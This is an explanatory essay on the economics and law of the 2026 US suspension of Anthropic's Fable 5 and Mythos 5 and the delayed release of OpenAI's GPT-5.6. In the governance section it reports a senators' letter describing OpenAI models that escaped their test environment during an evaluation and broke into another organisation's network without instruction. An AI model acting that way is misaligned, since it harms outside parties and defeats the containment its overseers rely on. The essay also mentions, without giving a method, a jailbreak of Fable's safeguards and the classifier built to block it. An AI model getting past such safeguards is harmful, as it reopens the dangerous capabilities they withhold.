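# The economics of government power to suspend or authorise deployed AI models

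## How developers earn money from deployed models, and where a government can intervene

Governments can control the sale of an AI model in two main ways. Release authorisation is a rule or practice that requires a developer to get the government's consent before selling a model. A suspension order requires the developer to stop or restrict access to a model that customers already use. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which few companies can afford to build. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using two frontier models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

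The cost of such an intervention depends on how the developer charges for the model and which bills it must pay even when nobody is using the model.

### How a hosted model earns money

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell access to hosted models. The developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, on servers that it or a cloud partner controls. A customer sends a request over the internet, and a server runs the model and returns the answer. Running a trained model is called inference.

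Developers charge for inference by the token, a short piece of text that is often a whole short word or a fragment of a longer one. They price input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) separately. The launch notice for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth below those of the previous version. At those rates, a lawyer who submits a 10,000-token contract and receives a 1,000-token summary pays 12 cents.

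*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, because inference uses them up at the moment of purchase. Unlike a car maker whose showroom closes for two weeks, a developer whose model is offline for that long has no stock to sell afterwards. It recovers only the revenue from work that customers postponed.

Individual and team subscribers pay a flat fee for access to a range of models, up to a usage limit. An order that removes one model doesn't end the subscription, so the developer loses money only as subscribers cancel, downgrade or get refunds. Revenue from customers who pay by usage, by contrast, can stop within the hour. At Anthropic, business customers who pay this way supplied roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

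Large customers often negotiate their own contracts. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let the customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice, and that the company has been trying to move such customers to non-cancellable multi-year deals, which offer cheaper tokens in return for a minimum spend. A minimum spend gives the developer some protection against a fall in demand. Whether it also protects against a government order depends on the contract's wording, since a customer may fairly object to paying for a model that the developer is no longer allowed to supply.

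Developers also sell through cloud marketplaces, online catalogues where Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other firms' software alongside their own computing services. Sales through these marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The cloud company collects the payment and keeps a share. Reuters calculated that share at about 16 cents in the dollar for 2025, according to 龙's Chinese-language article *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026). Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic and supply its servers, so a suspension hurts them financially too.

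Resale through cloud companies complicates revenue comparisons between developers. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. With a 16% commission, losing $100 of marketplace sales would reduce reported revenue by $100 under Anthropic's method and $84 under OpenAI's, although the developer would lose $84 after commission in both cases.

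### Costs that continue when sales stop

Training is the clearest fixed cost. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the arithmetic involved: training a model with *n* parameters on *d* tokens of text takes about 6*nd* operations, and generating *t* tokens for customers takes about 2*nt*. If *p* is the price of a token and *E* the number of operations that a dollar buys, then, in slightly simplified form:

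profit = *pt* − 2*nt*/*E* − 6*nd*/*E*

A suspension order sets *t* to zero. This eliminates revenue and the cost of serving customers, but does not change the training cost in the last term, which the developer paid before the first sale.

In that formula, the cost of serving rises and falls with sales. *SnowballCost* (2026), a study of what very long answers cost a provider, instead assumes that revenue depends on the number of tokens sold, while the cost of a server builds up by the second. Profit over a period *T* is then *T*(*rq* − *κ*), where *r* is revenue per token, *q* the average number of tokens generated per second, and *κ* the cost per second of keeping the server. As an invented example, suppose a server costs two cents a second and its output sells at $40 per million tokens. It breaks even at 500 tokens a second. At 1,000 it makes two cents a second, and with no requests it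 loses two cents a second for as long as the developer has to keep it.

Which formula fits depends on how the developer rents its servers. If it could return them at any time, serving would be a variable cost and a suspension would save some money. Frontier developers mostly cannot do this, because they reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The payments are spread over some two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so the amount due during any one suspension is far smaller than the total. But Kahn found that the company owes much of its cloud spending however little its customers use. It could gain flexibility by renting for shorter periods, and it has done some of this, at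 a price it describes in its filing as significantly higher.

Two things reduce this loss. First, some large contracts can be ended early. Either side can end Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That helps in a long suspension but not in one that ends within weeks. Second, and more usefully, a developer can use idle servers to run its older models or to do research, which took $9.7 billion of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion for serving customers. Research brings in no cash that month, but the developer still gets some use from the servers it is renting.

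Fixed costs matter more because a model has little time to earn them back. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates what OpenAI earned during the four months of 2025 in which GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue from all the company's products was about $6 billion, and the computing power to serve them cost about $4 billion. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. A rival model had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The estimate is rough, since it pools every product and depends on when GPT-5's development is assumed to have begun. Margins have also improved since then, and Anthropic now says that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. But a new model can still command a higher price only during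 its premium period, before rivals match it. GPT-5 led OpenAI's range for 127 days, so a week's suspension would have removed about a twentieth of that time.

### Where a state can act

A model passes through training, release, operation and retirement, and the developer's financial position is different at each stage.

| Stage | The developer's position | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
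| Training | Spends heavily, sells nothing | Require a licence to develop the model |
| Finished but unreleased | Has spent the money, waits for sales | Refuse or delay release, or allow it for selected customers only |
| In operation | Earns revenue, pays for servers | Set conditions, suspend the model, or order its permanent withdrawal |
| Retirement | Moves customers to a successor | Little that affects revenue |

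A licence is a formal permission with conditions attached. It can cover development, release, operation or export, and a government that can revoke a licence keeps power over the model long after granting it. Release authorisation can exist without a licence if developers in practice wait for an official's approval before they launch, even if no law requires them to.

The mildest control a government can impose on a model already on sale is to set conditions on its operation, such as requiring stronger safeguards or excluding certain users or uses. The developer can keep selling, but with higher costs or a smaller market. A suspension order stops some or all sales, but they may resume later, so the developer has reason to keep its customers informed and its servers ready. Permanent withdrawal rules out a return to sale. A long suspension can reduce earnings almost as much, because a model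 with a premium period of a few months may have little left to earn when the suspension ends.

Controls before and after release also affect different people. Refusing to authorise a model harms the developer and disappoints customers who had hoped to buy it, whereas suspending a deployed model cuts off customers who have already built it into their work. But some dangers become apparent only once many people are using a model, and a government that can act only before release cannot respond to them.

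Some states have preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. Britain long did this through the existing regulators of each sector, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Such a rule binds the bank or hospital that uses a model but leaves the model itself on the market. Ritchie and colleagues think this is insufficient for the most advanced systems and propose a regulator to oversee their development.

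A government may act through a formal legal power or through informal pressure. A formal order binds the developer, and a court may be able to review it. Informal pressure takes the form of a request, which a company that depends on official goodwill may find hard to refuse. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026 because the US government asked it to. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements and notes that the company complied under protest. An executive order signed that June had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. A request lets a government act quickly against a danger no statute anticipated. A month's delay costs the developer the same revenue whether it is ordered or requested, but a published order has a stated basis that lawyers can contest, and it may also have a stated end. A formal order may still lack these features. The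 Anthropic directive is unpublished, and Perez could find no stated legal basis for it.

The legal authority to stop a model is also separate from the technical means of stopping it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but this requirement doesn't settle who may order a stop. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The gap on resumption is probably the more expensive one for a developer with reserved servers, which it must keep paying for while the model is suspended.

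### Why a hosted model can be switched off and an open-weight model cannot be recalled

A hosted model produces every answer on a server that the developer or its partner controls, so they can obey a suspension order by refusing requests. All customers then lose access at once, including businesses that have built products on the model. Cloud companies that resell the model run some of the copies themselves, so they must carry out the order too.

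Cutting off only some customers is harder than cutting off all of them. Developers already control where processing takes place. For example, Anthropic charges 10% more to customers who want their requests handled only in the United States. But developers can't tell a user's nationality from the location of the server. A developer that has never checked its users' citizenship cannot exclude foreigners at short notice, so an order aimed at some users may shut out all of them.

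With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. At the common 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes (*From Hype to ROI*, 2026), so a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run it without contacting the developer again. A government can order the developer to take down the download and can forbid cloud companies within its jurisdiction to run the model. It cannot delete copies on private machines or on servers abroad, so it can control every copy only before the model is released.

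A business that runs an open-weight model on rented processors pays for the processors but not a token fee, according to *From Hype to ROI*, so the developer earns nothing from that use. Some developers of open-weight models also sell hosted access to them. A suspension order could end those sales while the model remained in circulation, which would cost the developer money but do much less to reduce the danger that prompted the order.

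### From an order to the developer's accounts

A suspension order affects a developer's finances in three ways. The most direct is lost sales, which equal the revenue the suspended model would have earned minus what customers spend on the developer's other models instead. The share of spending that moves to those models is the substitution rate, and a developer with a good second-best model may keep much of its income.

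A restriction on foreign users cuts a developer off from whole countries, and customers there may decide that a supplier subject to another government's orders is too risky to depend on. Some of them will stay away after access returns, so the developer can keep losing sales after the order ends.

Finally, a government can change what investors and managers expect. They estimate, however loosely, the probability that a government will suspend or restrict a developer's model in a given year. This probability is the suspension hazard. Even an order that lasts only days can raise their estimate, which raises the return that investors demand before they fund the next model. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum said in a report by Fortune (2026), four days after the order against Anthropic. The estimate can also fall if a government that has been acting case by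 case adopts rules clear enough for a developer to plan around.

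## The 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

The US government's order to Anthropic and its request to OpenAI came within two weeks of each other in June 2026. In both cases, officials feared that the models were good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to help attackers.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's statement of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable was the version for general use, with safeguards meant to block access to those abilities.

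Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch date several times and nobody objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had also helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it is fighting in court.

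Within days of the launch, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported finding a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without a Commerce Department licence, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted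 by News Times. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so that night it cut off every customer's access to both models but kept selling its older ones.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and co-chair of his council of science advisers, made the administration's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also quotes Sacks's claims that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the export control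 was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Officials also worried about who already had Mythos. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. This concern may help explain why the order covered Mythos, since the Amazon report was about Fable's safeguards. Export controls are also better suited to foreign access to a model than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign spy.

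Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, did not deny that the bypass worked but called the flaw narrow. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable, which would open up a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The bypass had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company said that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so consistently recalling products over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

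By 30 June Anthropic had test results to support this. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5.

Those results come from an interested party, but they are specific, and other researchers could repeat them. They show that the Amazon report itself revealed little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have gained by developing the technique further, which was the risk officials had to judge in a day. The government's technical case is harder to assess, because Lutnick's letter contained no evidence and officials later described their assessment only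 in general terms.

The accounts agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before it issued an order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted these requests.

Some observers suspected the order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Officials also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which weakens the theory that they were interested only in Anthropic, although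 they treated OpenAI more gently.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued daily. People familiar with the talks told Fortune (2026) that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

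On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, addressed to Brown. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, or to those organisations' foreign employees or its own. The annex named more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for these "trusted partners". But he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed off the market, so the less protected model returned first, presumably because the government could vet its users one by one.

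The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. It had been unavailable for about 18 days, after less than four days on sale. Access to Mythos returned more slowly, and on 9 July Quartz (2026) reported that only a narrow set of American organisations had it. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about readmitting other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos after the formal restriction ended.

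To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique described in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

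The new classifier raises more false alarms than the old one, interrupting ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and by its account the Amazon technique had got past the classifiers only within that margin. Anthropic was able to fix the flaw within weeks, as the government had wanted, but the fix made the product somewhat worse for legitimate users.

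Anthropic made four promises about future models:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with its own staff on hand to help.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up dedicated teams for joint security research and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
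- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparisons are right. Anthropic later published a version of the scale and invited criticism. A scale agreed in advance might have narrowed the June dispute, which was largely about severity, but the government would still have had to decide what score justified an order.

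### The legal instrument

The United States restricts exports of civilian technology with military or intelligence uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can act faster by sending one company a confidential "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a licence for a named item.

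Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had fairly regularly used such letters to control computer chips and chip-making equipment going to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a broader public rule. The department had never used one to control access to an AI model, or to cover every foreigner in the world.

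The June letter combined several rules:

1. Lutnick named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the items for which Anthropic needed a licence.
2. He applied the requirement to exports, re-exports and transfers to every country, allies included.
3. He included deemed exports. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as a foreign destination.
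4. He relied on two legal powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

This was formally a licence requirement, and Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply, but it worked as a ban because it took effect at once and the company had no licence. Anthropic got its models back without obtaining one, because Lutnick first exempted certain users and then dropped the requirement. The copy of the letter Bloomberg obtained states the legal basis that Perez could not find, but does not explain how the two models met the legal tests.

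The order was also issued without the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that is-informed letters "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process", according to S&P Global (2026). A single department could therefore act within a day of the companies' calls, without having to persuade officials in other departments who might have asked about the effect on allies or foreign researchers.

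Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They pointed out that the law on emerging technologies requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies such a technology, and asked whether the department had complied. Kessler's answer explained why BIS can send an is-informed letter without consultation. That defends the order where it relies on the power over military-intelligence risks, but not necessarily where it relies on the power over emerging technologies.

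### Is using a model an export?

The main legal doubt is what Anthropic was exporting. Nobody seriously disputes that sending a model's parameters abroad could be an export, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on the parameters would therefore affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

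The government might instead argue that a model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. The argument would justify only a narrower restriction than the one Lutnick imposed, since most of what customers ask a model has nothing to do with hacking.

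The letter did cover access itself, but the legal support is weakest there. BIS stated in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the customer never receives the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought BIS already had that power.

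The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory extract much of a model's ability, using the model becomes closer to obtaining it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison is fair as long as distillation is about as laborious as that reverse engineering. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models through distillation, which would help the government in court.

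The order was also much broader than the risk it was meant to address. It relied on a power concerning military intelligence in China, Russia and a few other countries, which is an odd basis for cutting off users such as a hospital in Denmark. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities give the government some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

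The order also raises a question under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The digital-rights group EFF compares the order to the export controls on encryption that it fought in the 1990s, when it helped to establish that computer code can count as protected speech. EFF also argues that people need access to the best AI tools to express themselves. The analogy is imperfect for a hosted model, because the encryption cases concerned people who wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic keeps its code secret and sells the model's answers. The constitutional argument is therefore stronger for the answers, which customers read and use as information, than for the model. The government could not easily have avoided this problem by using its economic sanctions powers instead, because the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials".

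No court ruled on whether the order exceeded the government's powers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable, filed a case in Washington on 23 June arguing that it did. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

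Rozenshtein judged the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face three days after the order, before its text was public. The later *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the text, calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. The essay's judgement seems better founded, at least for ordinary customers' access. But the legal weakness made no practical difference to Anthropic, which complied within hours and had its models back before any judge could rule. A short suspension is hard to challenge because the harm ends before a court can decide the case.

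### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve customers individually, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

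The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Officials cited no legal power. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary testing before release, but agencies were still working out the details.

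On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Press reports said the government had approved them. OpenAI said this restricted access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, foreign partners and network defenders. It had accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general launch.

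In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not build a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions, so it stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as critical. The company acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

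CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next round to go more smoothly.

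OpenAI and the White House disagree about whether the government gave permission. OpenAI said that it had received a green light. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and said that the timing and scope of a release were entirely the company's decision. The official's account matches the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but it is less convincing as a description of the preceding two weeks, when OpenAI sold to only about 20 customers despite wanting to sell to everyone.

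### An order and a request compared

| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Made by | Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices |
| State of the model | On sale for less than four days | Not yet released |
| Legal force | Licence requirement, with penalties | None claimed |
| Access at first | No customers | About 20 companies |
| General access | 1 July, for Fable | 9 July |
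| Time restricted | About 18 days | 13 days |

The GPT-5.6 request did less damage to customers than the suspension, mostly because no one had yet built the model into their work. OpenAI also had weeks of discussion to prepare, while Anthropic had 90 minutes. This difference arose partly because officials learned of the Fable jailbreak only after that model was on sale. They had fewer mild options with a live product and a developer they saw as unwilling.

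But a request is harder to contest than an order. One of Anthropic's customers sued the government over the order within 11 days, whereas someone who wanted GPT-5.6 in late June would have had to challenge a restriction that officials described as OpenAI's own choice.

The request was linked to the order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the scheme. Kessler said this after GPT-5.6's release, so it cannot prove why OpenAI agreed, but it does show that the official in charge of export controls saw the June order as a reason for other developers to comply.

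Kessler also defended the order on its merits. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that CAISI, not his own bureau, makes such assessments. He also presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for all frontier models. When asked whether the administration would publish industry-wide rules, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

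Kessler's written statement to the committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), did not mention Anthropic. In it, he asked Congress to raise the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

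Some critics of the process still wanted the government to be involved. In August a group of senators raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). The letter also described a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without instructions to do so. The senators concluded that the federal government "cannot be passive" as such abilities emerge.

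## Revenue lost to a suspension or a delayed release

A simple formula gives the revenue that a developer loses in a suspension:

lost revenue = *R* × *s* × (1 − *σ*) × *D* + *F* + *C*

Here *R* is the developer's daily revenue from all products, *s* is the suspended model's share of that revenue, *σ* is the substitution rate and *D* is the number of days. *F* is refunds, and *C* is the future spending lost from customers who leave for good.

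Anthropic took in $17.0 billion over the 92 days of the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. This estimate assumes that the suspended model supplies 20% of revenue and that 70% of the spending on it moves to other Anthropic models. An 18-day suspension, as long as Fable's, would then cost $185 million × 0.20 × 0.30 × 18, or about $200 million before refunds and customer departures. That is 1.2% of the quarter's revenue. At the same rate, the loss would reach $1 billion after 90 days.

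This example shows what such an order would cost Anthropic at its later size. The actual suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue averaged $127 million a day, and the same assumptions give a loss of $137 million. Daily revenue in June was probably somewhat higher than the quarterly average, because sales were growing so quickly. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, which works out at $129 million and $178 million a day.

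### The suspended model's share of revenue

The best evidence on Fable's share comes from Ramp, an American payments company that can see what its business customers spend on AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in the month after Fable's return, the model made up 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent. The sample leans towards technology firms, so Ramp thinks the true share was lower. Fortune (2026) reported that the share had stalled at about 11% by late August.

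In another set of Ramp figures, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Fable accounts for 8.0% of spending on Anthropic in July. But the ten models listed account for only 63% of that spending, and Fable makes up about 13% of the spending on those ten. The two estimates may therefore differ mainly in what they leave out.

A 20% share therefore looks too high for Fable, although it would suit a more popular flagship such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 23% of spending on OpenAI's models in the same Ramp data. The July figures may also understate what Fable would have earned in June without an order. Fable returned with a classifier that interrupted more ordinary work, and some businesses may have hesitated to adopt a model that had just become unavailable. Ramp, however, attributes the slow uptake to price.

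### How much of the spending stays with the developer

Fable launched at $50 per million output tokens. That was twice the price of Opus 4.8, the previous flagship, as Keegan, in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a locked-down, safer version of Mythos*, noted on launch day. If every Fable customer had gone back to Opus and used the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have kept only half of the spending. So the substitution rate can be well below the share of customers who stay. It is the product of three numbers:

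*σ* = share of work that stays × relative number of tokens × relative price

Opus is half the price, so a 70% rate requires all the work to stay with Anthropic and use 1.4 times as many tokens. This is possible, because a weaker model often needs more attempts. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reports that early customers told Anthropic they needed fewer rounds of work with Fable, though nobody had measured the effect independently. If a tenth of the work had gone to other suppliers and the rest had used 1.2 times as many tokens, the rate would have been 54%.

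However, a company with a fixed monthly AI budget may spend all of it on Opus when Fable is unavailable, which would put the rate near 100%. Customers had also used Fable for less than four days, so few can have rebuilt their products around it. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool and its fastest-growing line, ran on the Opus and Sonnet models, which the order did not cover.

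The table gives the loss from an 18-day suspension at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, before refunds and departures.

| Suspended model's share of revenue | 50% substitution | 70% substitution | 90% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $133m | $80m | $27m |
| 11.4% | $190m | $114m | $38m |
| 20% | $333m | $200m | $67m |

The substitution rate matters at least as much as the share, and there is less evidence about it. The rate would probably be lower for a model that had been on sale for six months, because customers would have designed work that only that model could do. An order covering all of a developer's models would leave customers with none of that developer's models to switch to. At $185 million a day, an 18-day shutdown of everything Anthropic sells would cost it about $3.3 billion in revenue.

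### Refunds and customers who leave

Subscribers were due to get Fable at no extra cost until 22 June and pay for it with usage credits after that. For ten of the 18 days of suspension, Anthropic would therefore have earned nothing extra from subscribers' use of the model.

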